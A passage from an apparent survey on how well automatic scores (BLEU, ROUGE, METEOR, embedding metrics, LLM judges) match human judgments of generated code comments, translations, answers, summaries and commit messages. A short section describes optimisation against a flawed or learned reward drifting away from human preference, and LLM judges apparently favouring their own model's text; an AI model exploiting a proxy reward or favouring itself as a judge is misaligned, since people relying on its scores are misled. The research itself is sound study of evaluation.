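The fault is common to any text that people can word correctly in more than one way. Researchers described it for machine translation in 2006, before neural networks wrote code comments, and later found it in question answering and summarisation. The systems in those studies are long out of date, but some of the experiments go further than the ones on comments. For example, researchers rewrote the references, or optimised a model's output for the score and then had people judge it.

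### Translation

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, asked how many different sentences would get the same BLEU score. Their example is a clumsy machine translation, 18 words and punctuation marks long, about a man boarding a plane to Miami. Ten of its adjacent word pairs also occur in the four reference translations. Cutting the sentence at every pair that doesn't match leaves eight pieces, such as "he was" and "to the American plane". Shuffling these pieces doesn't lower the score, because BLEU doesn't depend on where a matching sequence stands in the sentence. The pieces have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, one of which begins "which will he was, when taken".

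Shuffling hardly matters for comments, because current models write grammatical sentences, but replacing words does. Two words in the translation, "when" and "taken", appear in none of the references, and replacing them with "black" and "helicopters" would not change the score. BLEU, like METEOR, treats all unmatched words alike, so a false word lowers a comment's BLEU score no more than a harmless synonym in the same place.

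BLEU also misranked real systems. In a 2005 evaluation of seven Arabic-to-English entries, the one that people ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers had helped produce its translations by choosing among machine-translated phrases and editing the result. The other six entries were fully automatic and worked in similar ways, and most were tuned to maximise BLEU. Among those six, the squared correlation between BLEU and human ratings of how much meaning the translation kept was 0.87, but it fell to 0.14 when the human-assisted entry was included. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways.

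A high correlation can also depend on one or two very bad systems, as Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) showed in *Tangled up in BLEU*. They reanalysed the 2019 results of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly contests for translation systems and the metrics that score them. For English to German, BLEU had a correlation of 0.97 with human ratings over 22 systems, but 0.81 without two outliers. For English to Kazakh, leaving out two of eleven systems lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.58. Removing an outlier that BLEU misjudges can instead raise the correlation, which rose from 0.83 to 0.97 for Gujarati to English. Hu and colleagues' comparison of three comment models may have the same problem, because the model that BLEU and the readers both ranked last was far worse than the other two.

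Mathur and colleagues then looked at 1,362 pairs of systems. When one system led by one or two BLEU points, the size of lead that most papers reported, human raters saw a real improvement only about half the time. Even with a lead of three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. This is consistent with the two-point threshold that Roy and colleagues found for code comments a year later. Mathur's team recommended chrF or embedding metrics instead, which made fewer mistakes. But mistakes common to all five metrics they compared made up more than half of each metric's total, so changing the metric would solve only part of the problem.

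Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, kept the metric but had linguists paraphrase the existing German references as much as possible without changing the meaning. Human translators tend to follow the word order and phrasing of the original, so a system that does the same matches more of their words. The team then scored three English-to-German systems. The first was trained only on translated sentence pairs, the second also rewrote its output to sound more natural, and the third had extra training data made from ordinary German text.

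| | Translated pairs only | With rewriting step | With extra German data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating (0 to 100) | 84.5 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| BLEU, standard references | 39.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| BLEU, paraphrased references | 12.5 | 12.7 | 12.9 |

With the standard references, BLEU put the worst system first. With the paraphrases, it ranked the systems in the same order as the raters, although the gaps of 0.2 points are far too small to rely on alone. Stronger evidence comes from all 22 systems in the 2019 contest, where the paraphrases raised Kendall's tau between BLEU and the human ranking from 0.72 to 0.79, and from the previous year's data, where it rose from 0.75 to 0.91.

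The matching phrases explain much of the improvement. With standard references, the most frequent four-token match for one leading system was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which occurred 28 times. With paraphrased references, the top matches were phrases with more content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia". Stock phrases such as "delegates to the" probably affect the scores of code comments in the same way.

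Freitag's team also found that more references of the same kind didn't help. Letting BLEU match either of two ordinary translations gave a tau of 0.75, slightly below the second translation alone. Paraphrasing might suit code comments, because the paraphraser needs only the existing comment. It would help when a generated comment words the same content differently, but a paraphrase still mentions only what the original developer chose to mention.

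WMT now treats human ratings as the standard and tests automatic scores against them. In its 2025 contest, described in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the errors in each translation. For 14 of the 16 language pairs, they then scored the translation from 0 to 100. For the other two, the score was calculated from the errors, with one point deducted for each minor error and five for each major one.

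The organisers compared 48 automatic raters with these human scores. Raters based on large language models were best at deciding which of two systems was better. On single passages, though, chrF was in the top three, along with two embedding metrics that also compare the output with a reference. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs more analysis. They had used chrF to choose which passages people would rate, picking those the systems had translated most differently, and this may have helped chrF. The result is still good evidence that character matching can be useful when professional translators have written the references.

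WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every submitted system except obvious outliers, instead of using automatic scores to drop the weak ones. It also made references optional in its contest for metrics. The references that exist are machine translations that people have edited or that the organisers have selected and reviewed automatically, so a string-matching metric would reward a system for resembling another machine's output. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the findings of that contest, subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

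### Question answering

Questions with short factual answers should suit exact match better than comments do, because a name or a date leaves little choice of wording. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, tested this on 301 questions from a popular benchmark. Exact match in this field is fairly lenient. It ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, and a question can have several accepted answers. Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 different answers from twelve models without knowing which model had written them, and a third settled the 202 disagreements. These are the results for four of the models:

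| Model | Exact match | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6% | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, with 64 example answers | 33.9% | 75.8% |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% |

On exact match, InstructGPT, an early chat-style model from OpenAI, scored far below two older systems that search Wikipedia. But human judges rated it the best of all twelve models when it was given examples. Kendall's tau between exact match and human judgment was only 0.23 across the twelve.

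The two InstructGPT rows come from the same model. The examples raised its exact match by 21 points and its real accuracy by only about four, so most of the gain came from learning the expected format. Models that write comments in different styles could also score differently because of format rather than accuracy.

Kamalloo and colleagues classified the 493 correct answers that had not matched any listed answer. About half meant the same as a listed answer, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 21% answered questions for which the benchmark listed only some of the right answers. A further 15% were either more specific or less specific than the listed answer, such as "1960" for "July 4, 1960". Some failures came from errors in the benchmark, such as naming the K'iche' as Mexico's largest ethnic group.

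*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) reports that string matching in question answering often rejects answers that people accept but rarely accepts ones that people reject. A short answer that contains the right name is usually right. Overlap metrics lack this safeguard when they score whole sentences.

### Summaries

Reddit users sometimes add a short summary to a long post, as developers add a docstring to a function. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI used these summaries as references and first trained language models to imitate them. They then collected about 65,000 of people's choices between two summaries, trained a second model to predict these choices, and used its predictions as the reward for further training.

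People preferred the resulting summaries to the ones the posters had written, so the reference was often the worse text, as with code comments. They chose the smaller model's summary in 61% of comparisons, and the larger model's in about 65% even after the team corrected for length.

ROUGE became less informative as the models improved. When people compared two summaries from models trained only by imitation, ROUGE matched their choice about 57% of the time. For pairs from the model trained on human preferences, the match rate fell to about 50%, no better than chance. Part of the drop may have come from pairs that were closer in quality and harder to tell apart. But the model trained to predict people's choices still matched them 62% of the time on these pairs, so a better metric could detect differences.

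This is more direct evidence than translation provides. Mathur and colleagues looked for the same decline among the best translation systems and concluded that 10 to 15 systems per language pair were too few to show it. If ROUGE behaves the same way for comments, the fairly high correlations from 2022 would overstate how well it evaluates current models.

### Commit messages and review comments

Commit messages are closer to code comments. A good one says what changed and why. In *Evaluating Generated Commit Messages with Large Language Models*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 400 changes to Python and Java projects, each with the developer's message and one from a language model. Six developers with more than five years' experience rated all 800 messages from 0 to 4 on how well they described the change and how well they explained it. The raters could look at the code but didn't know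 who had written each message.

To make the quality vary, the team told the models to write 20% of the generated messages badly. This should have made the metrics' task easier, but for generated messages the Spearman correlations with the ratings were low:

| Score | What changed | What changed, good references only | Why it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
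| METEOR | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 as a judge | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.78 |

The middle column covers the 236 changes where raters scored the developer's message at least 2.5 for describing the change. Removing the other 164 raised METEOR's correlation noticeably, but it was still well below that of the GPT-4 judge, which was given the code change but no reference.

Zeng and colleagues then read the messages on which METEOR and people disagreed most. People rated 101 messages in the top 30% that METEOR scored in the bottom 30%, and the reverse happened once. These percentages must refer to ranges of the rating scales, not shares of the messages, because 101 such disagreements among 400 messages would produce a negative correlation. The imbalance is therefore partly because people rated most of the messages highly, while METEOR rarely gives a high score to anything but a near copy.

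The team attributed only 22 of the mismatches to different wording for the same content, as when a developer wrote "Remove duplicated assignment" and the model wrote "Remove redundant GcsClient instantiation". In 32 cases the developer's message was vague or incomplete, and in 11 it contained details or reasons that the generated one lacked. In the largest group, 45, the two messages described the same change from different points of view. One developer wrote that a new option lets hashes create new threads, while the model named the new parameter and the function call that had changed. A list of synonyms can't match such a pair, because the messages make different statements, both of them true.

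*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests metrics on code review comments, the remarks colleagues make on a proposed change before a project accepts it. Its benchmark contains 2,269 real reviews that went through several rounds, and its references describe the defects that reviewers raised. Four senior developers read a tenth of the comments that models had generated for these reviews and decided which of the known defects each had found. Agreement with the developers, measured by weighted kappa (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance agreement), was 0.27 for BLEU-4 and 0.21 for ROUGE-L. Three LLM judges reached 0.55 to 0.60 when they rated each comment's quality from the code, and 0.67 to 0.73 when they checked whether a comment had found a particular defect.

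The comparison puts the overlap metrics at some disadvantage. Weighted kappa depends on the scores themselves as well as their order, so a metric that ranked the comments well but gave them all low scores would still do badly. The judges that looked for particular defects also answered almost the same question as the developers. But like BLEU, these judges give a model no credit for finding a real defect that the reviewers missed.

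### When the score becomes the training signal

An unfair score does more harm in training than in a benchmark, because the model changes in response to it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs and a reward function scores them. Training then makes outputs with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely. Suppose a model writes each of the three comments on the function that counts active users equally often. This is how far each comment's reward lies above or below the average:

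| Candidate | Human judgment (1 or 0) | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Returns the number of active users." | +0.33 | +0.18 | +0.29 | 0 |
| B: "Count the users who are currently active." | +0.33 | −0.35 | −0.38 | 0 |
| C: "Return the number of inactive users." | −0.67 | +0.18 | +0.10 | 0 |

A reward that follows human judgment makes the false comment, C, rarer. ROUGE-L makes it more common, at the expense of the true comment B. METEOR does the same at first, until the model writes A so often that the average reward rises above C's score. With exact match, the model learns nothing from these three comments because they all get the same reward.

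The defence of BLEU as a score for whole test sets is less convincing when the metric is a training reward, because the reward goes to single outputs. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) makes this point about ROUGE, which agrees well with people when it compares whole systems but could hardly identify the summaries people liked among 2,500 individual ones. Random errors in the reward can still average out over many training steps, but a consistent penalty for rewording adds up. The paper instead used a reward learned from human ratings, which needs no reference summary. People rated the resulting summaries significantly higher than those of the best earlier systems.

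Stiennon and colleagues tested the effect of optimisation with a simpler method. They generated several summaries of each post, kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward learned from human choices, and had people compare it with the poster's own summary. As they chose from more summaries, quality rose at first and then stopped improving. It peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with the learned reward, even though ROUGE compares each summary with the poster's and the learned reward does not.

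Learned rewards have faults too. When the researchers trained heavily against an early version, its predictions became the opposite of people's preferences. Later versions tended to favour longer summaries, but they were good at detecting small changes of meaning. When the researchers altered reference summaries by swapping the roles of the people in them, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time. Such a swap would barely change an overlap metric's score, because nearly all the words stay the same.

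Exact match is a safer reward in that it rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many right ones. In Kamalloo and colleagues' data, people accepted 71.4% of the answers InstructGPT gave without examples in the prompt, while exact match accepted 12.6%. As a training reward, exact match would have treated 82% of the model's correct answers as wrong. The model could avoid this penalty fairly easily by learning to answer with just a name or a date, which is no loss to the user.

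Comments have no such way around the problem. In the earlier calculation, exact match would give no reward to 89% of a model's comments, although all of them are correct. The model could raise its reward only by guessing developers' phrasing better, and it can guess stock phrases most reliably.

Data filters can do the same damage without reinforcement learning. If a team generated comments to use as training data and kept only those with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 against the developer's comment, it would keep A and C and discard B. On Guelman and colleagues' Java comments, a filter requiring a BLEU score above 18.9 would have dropped a larger share of the superior comments than of those that needed major changes.

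Choosing outputs by their metric scores also distorts later evaluation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) cautions that its automatic ranking may favour systems that generate several translations and use a metric to choose among them. Similarly, if a comment generator chose among its drafts with an overlap metric, its score on that metric would overstate how good its comments seem to readers.

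### What the code adds

A grader doesn't always need a reference. Some raters in WMT's contests compare a translation with the original sentence. Similarly, a summary can be checked against the post it summarizes, and a comment against the code it describes. When GPT-4 judged commit messages against the code changes, its ratings matched the developers' ratings about as closely as the developers' ratings matched one another.

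Unlike a foreign sentence or a Reddit post, code can also be run to check a comment about it. Given three accounts, one of them active, the function that counts active users returns 1. If "Return the number of inactive users" were true, the function would return 2, so that comment is false whatever its score. B is correct for this case, even though it shares only three words with the reference.

Running the code can't confirm the reason a comment gives. The GPT-4 judge correlated most strongly with the developers, at 0.78, on how well a message explained why the code had changed. But a code change seldom shows whether the stated reason is the real one, so this correlation may mostly reflect whether the message gave a reason at all.

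## Do scores that compare meaning do better?

Two kinds of score are meant to capture a comment's meaning rather than its wording. An embedding metric turns texts into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. An LLM judge is a large language model instructed to rate the comment, usually with access to the code. In most studies, both agree with human readers better than overlap metrics do, but how much better depends heavily on which comments the readers saw and what they had to judge.

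### Words as vectors

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to a piece of text. Texts that the network treats alike get vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how similar the directions are:

```
cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)
```

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96, though real embeddings have hundreds of entries rather than two.

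BERTScore uses BERT or a similar language model to give each word, or piece of a word, a vector that depends on the sentence around it. It finds the closest reference word for each candidate word and averages these best similarities to get precision. It then finds the closest candidate word for each reference word and averages those similarities to get recall. The score is the harmonic mean of the two. *Can Large Language Models Serve as Evaluators for Code Summarization?* (Wu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. (This is not the Wu whose team compared ways of splitting code.) The best similarities for the candidate's words are 0.87 and 0.93, so precision is 0.90. For the reference's words they are 0.87, 0.48 and 0.93, so recall is 0.76 and the score is 0.82.

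The method should help candidate B, "Count the users who are currently active", because "count" can get partial credit for its similarity to "number". It also helps candidate C, the false "Return the number of inactive users". Suppose identical words have a similarity of 1, "count" and "number" have 0.7, as do "active" and "inactive", and every other word has a similarity of 0.5 to its best match. B would then score 0.76, far above its 0.31 on ROUGE-L, but C would score 0.95. Even if "inactive" had a similarity of 0 to every word in the reference, C would score 0.83, because its other five words match perfectly.

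### Why opposites can lie close together

The assumption that "active" and "inactive" have similar vectors follows from how these models learn. *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* describes a common training method, which hides some words in a sentence and trains the model to predict them. Both words fit in "Return the number of ___ users". They have the same grammar, occur in text about the same subject and tend to have the same neighbours, so the model must make similar predictions around both and probably learns similar vectors for them. The training text seldom shows whether the users were actually active.

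A cosine similarity of −1 doesn't mean that two texts contradict each other. The score combines every way in which two words can be related into a single number, and a shared topic raises it a lot. If the software splits "inactive" into "in" and "active", the second piece may match the "active" in the reference almost perfectly.

Sentence embeddings represent a whole sentence as one vector instead of matching single words. Sentence-BERT, a widely used example, builds on BERT and compares two sentences by the cosine similarity of their vectors. Word order and sentence length matter less, which should help B. But C shares five of its six words with the reference, and both sentences are about counting users by account status. Unless the network was trained to treat the one word that differs as decisive, their vectors will be close.

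### Comparing the comment with the code

SIDE compares a comment directly with the code, without a reference comment. Its score is the cosine similarity between a vector for the code and a vector for the comment. The vectors come from a general language model trained further on 164,923 Java methods from CodeSearchNet using contrastive learning. Each training example contained a method, its developer's summary and an unsuitable summary. Training moved the method's vector closer to the developer's summary and away from the unsuitable one.

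The unsuitable summaries were mostly comments from other methods, chosen at random. The developers feared that these were too easy to reject, so for about 15% of the methods they also used inline comments that described less than a quarter of the statements. These harder examples barely changed the results. Neither kind of example resembles "Return the number of inactive users", which fits the topic of the function and covers all of it, so SIDE had little chance to learn that one word can make such a comment false.

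The study tested SIDE on 5,201 of the human ratings that Roy and colleagues had collected, calculating how much each metric helped to predict them. With SIDE rescaled to the raters' scale, a comment that scored one point higher had 63% higher odds of a better rating for content. The figure for Sentence-BERT was 11%, and the overlap metrics added even less. A much simpler score, the share of words in the comment that also occur in the code (allowing for one changed letter), came second with 37%. Much of SIDE's advantage may therefore come from using the code at all, rather than from how it compares the code with the comment.

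Because SIDE ignores the reference, it can score comments more accurately when the reference is poor, as two examples from the study show. In one, the developer's comment said only that the method was not yet documented. A generated comment described the method well, and people rated it 0.88 out of 1. SIDE gave it 0.91, while the reference-based scores were low. In the other, a model had copied a poor reference exactly, and SIDE gave the copy 0.15, while the reference-based metrics gave it full marks. However, SIDE also gave 0.87 to a correct but very general summary that readers disliked. The other metrics marked this summary down because it lacked an example that the reference included.

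*CIDRe* (Dziuba and Malykh, 2025) combines a score like SIDE's with three others. The first measures how many of the words in the code's names reappear in the comment, the second checks whether the comment documents every parameter, exception and return value, and the third is the comment's length in characters. A classifier trained on comments that people labelled good or bad turns the four scores into a probability that the comment is good. The team labelled 840 Russian-language comments, and the good ones averaged 470 characters, compared with 343 for the bad ones.

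On 100 test comments, CIDRe's cross-entropy, an error measure that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, was 1.35, against 5.32 for SIDE. The comparison is unfair to SIDE because its cosine similarities are not probabilities. CIDRe's result is also worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every comment a 50% chance of being good. CIDRe has another weakness that matters for the running example, because only its SIDE-like part has any chance of catching a false comment that mentions every parameter, reuses the code's vocabulary and is long enough.

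### How much better the vectors do

Robinson and Kummerfeld (2025), in *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation*, compared these scores with Roy and colleagues' ratings of overall quality and Haque and colleagues' ratings of similarity to the reference. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Metric | Compares the comment with | Overall quality | Similarity to the reference |
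|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | reference | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| BLEU | reference | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| METEOR | reference | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| Sentence-BERT | reference | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| voyage-code-3 | reference | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| SIDE | code | 0.38 | 0.32 |

SIDE's scores matched readers' judgments of quality better than those of any overlap metric. SIDE did worst on similarity, as one would expect of a score that ignores the reference. voyage-code-3, a commercial embedding model for code, had the best result on both sets, but its lead over METEOR on similarity was not statistically significant.

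The correlations with quality are low, but disagreement among the raters limits how high they can go. Crupi and colleagues considered using the same data but decided against it, partly because the raters agreed so little. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was about 0.2 for the content ratings. Each comment had an average of 2.7 ratings. If the overall ratings are equally noisy, the average of 2.7 of them would have a reliability of about 0.41, and even a perfect score could correlate with that average at only about 0.64, the square root of the reliability. The correlation of 0.43 for voyage-code-3 is then about two thirds of the maximum possible.

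Newer embedding models account for much of the improvement. BERTScore did no better than the best overlap metric on a third set of ratings, collected by Wu, Wan and their team. BERTScore and the best of six BLEU variants both had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with the readers' average rating.

### Asking a language model

Crupi and colleagues give an LLM judge a function and a comment on it. The judge rates the comment from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good) on content adequacy, conciseness, and fluency and understandability, and gives a reason for each rating. The prompt contains no reference comment, so the judge has to compare the comment with the code.

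They also tried adding the detailed instructions they had given their human raters, having the model reason step by step before rating, and doing both. The plain prompt worked best overall. With the extra instructions, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median human rating for content, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.58 to 0.52 on Java comments and from 0.63 to 0.55 on Python comments. The choice of model mattered far more. GPT-3.5-turbo's agreement on content was under 0.2 in both languages, and agreement for the largest CodeLlama model, with 34 billion parameters, was −0.11 and −0.10, slightly worse than chance.

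In CodeRPE, a method from Wu, Wan and colleagues, the model also plays a role: a code reviewer, the code's author, an editor or a systems analyst. It rates coherence, consistency with the code, fluency and relevance one at a time, each from 0 to 4. The prompt includes four examples with human ratings, and the model replies with only a number. Fifteen students rated the same 300 comments, which five older neural models had written.

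With GPT-4 as the reviewer, the average Spearman correlation with the students' ratings was 0.82, against 0.64 for BERTScore. The choice of role hardly mattered, since all four roles gave correlations between 0.80 and 0.82 when the judge had no reference. Adding examples to the prompt helped an older model a little, as did averaging three runs, but asking it to give a score and then explain it lowered its average correlation from 0.72 to 0.68.

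The gain looks smaller when measured by how often each metric agrees with the students on which of two comments is better. Ignoring ties, Kendall's tau implies that CodeRPE without a reference would agree about 78% of the time, compared with about 75% for BERTScore and 73% for the best BLEU variant.

Both studies that tested a judge with and without the reference found that it made little difference. CodeRPE's correlation was 0.82 either way. When Robinson and Kummerfeld asked Claude for one overall rating of each comment, the ratings' correlation with overall quality was 0.47 with the reference and 0.46 without. So judges seem to rely mainly on the code, and developers can use them on functions that nobody has documented. A reference could still help when the developer knew something the code doesn't show, but these datasets are a weak test of that because their summaries are mostly short.

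In Robinson and Kummerfeld's study, Claude's ratings had the highest correlation with overall quality, at 0.47, but its lead over the embedding model voyage-code-3 was not statistically significant. A GPT model reached 0.42 and the open model OLMo 0.35. The researchers had tuned the prompt on Claude, which gave it an advantage. On similarity to the reference, the judges' correlations were between 0.48 and 0.61, significantly lower than the embedding model's. This is hardly a fault, because a judge that rates a good comment highly despite its different wording will disagree with people who rate similarity.

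The judges were worse at separating one quality from another. When Robinson and Kummerfeld asked only about conciseness, the ratings correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings of adequacy and at 0.35 with people's ratings of conciseness. Asking about accuracy or adequacy gave almost the same correlations. In one case, the model's explanation for a low conciseness rating was that the summary contained incorrect information. A judge's overall rating may therefore be more trustworthy than its ratings on separate criteria, which can seem more informative than they are.

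Both methods are affordable for most studies. Claude cost 2.4 cents per comment, so rating comments for the 26,897 Java methods in CodeSearchNet's test set would cost about $650. With voyage-code-3, it would cost about five cents.

### Newer models on the same comments

More capable models might be expected to agree better with people. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, tested this on Crupi and colleagues' 1,163 summaries with the same prompt. They also tried CodeVisionary, in which several agents rate a comment and negotiate a score, and SE-Jury, which combines several ways of judging. Both ran on the smaller model GPT-5.4-mini. For comparison, the team took each human rater in turn and measured how well that person agreed with the median of the other two. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, calculated afresh for GPT-4-turbo:

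| Judge | Content, Java | Content, Python | Conciseness, Java | Conciseness, Python | Fluency, Java | Fluency, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.46 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
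| CodeVisionary | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| SE-Jury | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.19 | −0.24 | 0.18 | 0.34 |

Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-4-turbo in three of the six columns, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in one each. Every judge was significantly below the human rater in every column, except CodeVisionary on conciseness, and CodeVisionary was close to chance on fluency.

This doesn't show that newer models understand code comments less well. Krippendorff's alpha depends on the level of the ratings as well as their order, so a judge that ranked the comments as people did but rated each one a point lower would get a low alpha. Crupi and colleagues had also chosen the prompt because it suited GPT-4-turbo. Its wording may have distorted the conciseness ratings, because it defines conciseness as "the extent to which the comment contains unnecessary information". A model that took this literally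 would rate wordy comments highly, which could produce negative agreement like SE-Jury's.

He and colleagues also made a comparison that is biased in favor of the judge over human raters. On the summaries where all three raters gave different scores, the raters' agreement on content was around zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. The bias arises because the team selected these summaries for the raters' disagreement, and the judge had no part in the selection. If three people give a comment 2, 3 and 5, a fourth reader who says 3 will match the median without judging any better than they do. When He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the judge's place and selected summaries on which the other two disagreed, that rater's lead was even larger than GPT-4-turbo's on the same comments.

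The same correction applies to the GPT-4 judge that rated commit messages for Zeng and colleagues. On how well a message described the change, GPT-4's agreement with the median of all six developers was only 0.41, while a single developer's agreement with the median of the other five was 0.65. On how well the message explained the reason for the change, the two were nearly equal, at 0.75 for GPT-4 and 0.78 for a single developer. Before the correction, GPT-4 had seemed to agree with the developers about as closely as they agreed with one another.

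### Checking one sentence at a time

A single rating for a whole comment doesn't show where the error is. *ReFEree* describes a method that splits a comment into sentences and has a language model check each one for four kinds of error: a wrong name, a wrong type, a wrong account of what the code does, and irrelevant or invented context. The categories come from errors that people found in 300 comments written by three models. Wrong accounts of what the code does made up 35% of those errors, and irrelevant context made up 33%.

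The method also looks up the project's own definitions of the functions, classes and variables that the code uses, and gives them to the model. This addresses a weakness seen in CodeRPE. In one example, a Java method calls two others, `po` and `pln`, and a generated comment said that it prints a string followed by a newline. The judge gave the comment full marks for consistency, although the prompt didn't include the code of either called method, so the judge must have guessed their behaviour from their names.

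Each check gives 1 if the sentence passes and 0 if it fails, and the final score is the average of all the checks. To test it, the researchers had ChatGPT write long comments on 2,055 Python and Java functions and told it to include at least one false sentence in each. Three language models proposed labels for how accurate the comments were, and three people then corrected them. These are some of the Spearman correlations with the final labels:

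| Method | Uses | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | reference | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore | reference | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Sentence-BERT | reference | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| SIDE | code | −0.06 | 0.02 |
| CodeRPE | code | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| G-Eval, a general LLM judge | code | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| ReFEree without project definitions | code | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| ReFEree | code and project | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The embedding metrics were almost useless on this benchmark. One comment contains several errors, including the claim that a function returns a list of the parts of a web address when it returns the address itself. People rated the comment's accuracy at 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. BERTScore gave it 0.81 and SIDE 0.85, while ReFEree gave it 0.55. The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage, since SIDE was trained on short summaries and a short reference covers few of the details in a long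 comment. Even so, a score that gives more weight to a comment's topic than to its accuracy will fail on text that is fluent, on topic and partly false.

CodeRPE's correlation was about 0.8 in its own study but only 0.4 on this benchmark. As with the overlap metrics, the correlation is higher when quality varies widely. The old neural models sometimes wrote gibberish, while every comment in this benchmark reads well and has something wrong with it. The older datasets therefore probably overstate how well LLM judges assess comments by current models. ReFEree's advantage may also be somewhat inflated, because language models drafted the labels and people who correct a draft tend to leave most of it unchanged.

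Averaging the checks can also hide an error in a long comment. If "Return the number of inactive users" were the whole comment, it would fail one check in four and score 0.75. If it were one sentence in an otherwise correct ten-sentence docstring, it would fail one check in forty, and the docstring would score 0.975. The sentence would mislead a developer who relied on it just as badly in either case. The list of failed checks is more useful than the average because it shows a reviewer which sentence to fix. *ReFEree* reports that the model was right on about 93% of the individual checks, but when errors are rare, a checker can be highly accurate while seldom reporting any.

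### Biases and the remedies people have tried

When a judge chooses between two comments, their order can change its choice, as Katzy and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. The judges described above avoid this by rating one comment at a time, but good comments then tend to get the same rating. Claude gave the top rating to 92.7% of the summaries it wrote for Robinson and Kummerfeld, so the ratings can barely distinguish one good model from another. Comparing pairs would separate good models better, and a researcher can control for order by repeating each comparison with the comments swapped.

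The 92.7% may also reflect a preference for Claude's own writing. Robinson and Kummerfeld take it as a warning of such bias, but they had no human ratings of the same summaries, and Claude may have written good ones. Their GPT judge, however, ranked the systems built on GPT-4 last. For code, Crupi and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo overrated its own functions more than those of other models, but the difference was negligible. All the judges rejected many correct functions written by human programmers. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of those in Java, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions. The higher rate may partly reflect difficulty, since the human solutions include problems that no model solved.

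The same doubt applies to CodeRPE's comparison of six comment generators, because the judge was an OpenAI model and one of the generators was ChatGPT. The judge gave ChatGPT's comments about 90% of full marks and the next best system's between 55% and 70%. Earlier work had ranked ChatGPT below that system on BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. Human ratings of GPT models' comments in other studies suggest that the judge was closer to the truth than those metrics, but without human ratings of these comments, the size of the gap is uncertain.

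Length is less of a problem than studies of other text suggest. Robinson and Kummerfeld found almost no correlation between a comment's length and its rating for most of their judges. Their comments were one-line summaries, though, so the result may not hold for long docstrings.

The usual way to offset one judge's preferences is to use several judges. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review of the field, describes a study that used two judges, with a third to break ties, and found moderate to strong correlations with human judgments. In He and colleagues' tests of CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, by contrast, every member of a panel was the same model with different instructions. Such a panel can reduce random variation in the ratings, but it keeps the model's preferences, and neither panel did consistently better than GPT-5.4-mini on its own.

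Ghrab, Dhieb and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Code Documentation Generation and Multi-Judge Evaluation*, used a more varied panel. Eight models from the Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama families wrote documentation for PyMedPhys, an open-source medical physics library, and four judges from the same families rated it on nine criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 4.68 out of 5 and Llama 4 Scout last with 2.70. Favoritism by the Gemini judge can't easily explain Gemini's lead, because each judge had only a quarter of the vote. That judge would have had to overrate its family by more than two points on every criterion to produce the gap in unweighted scores between the second Gemini model and the best model from another family.

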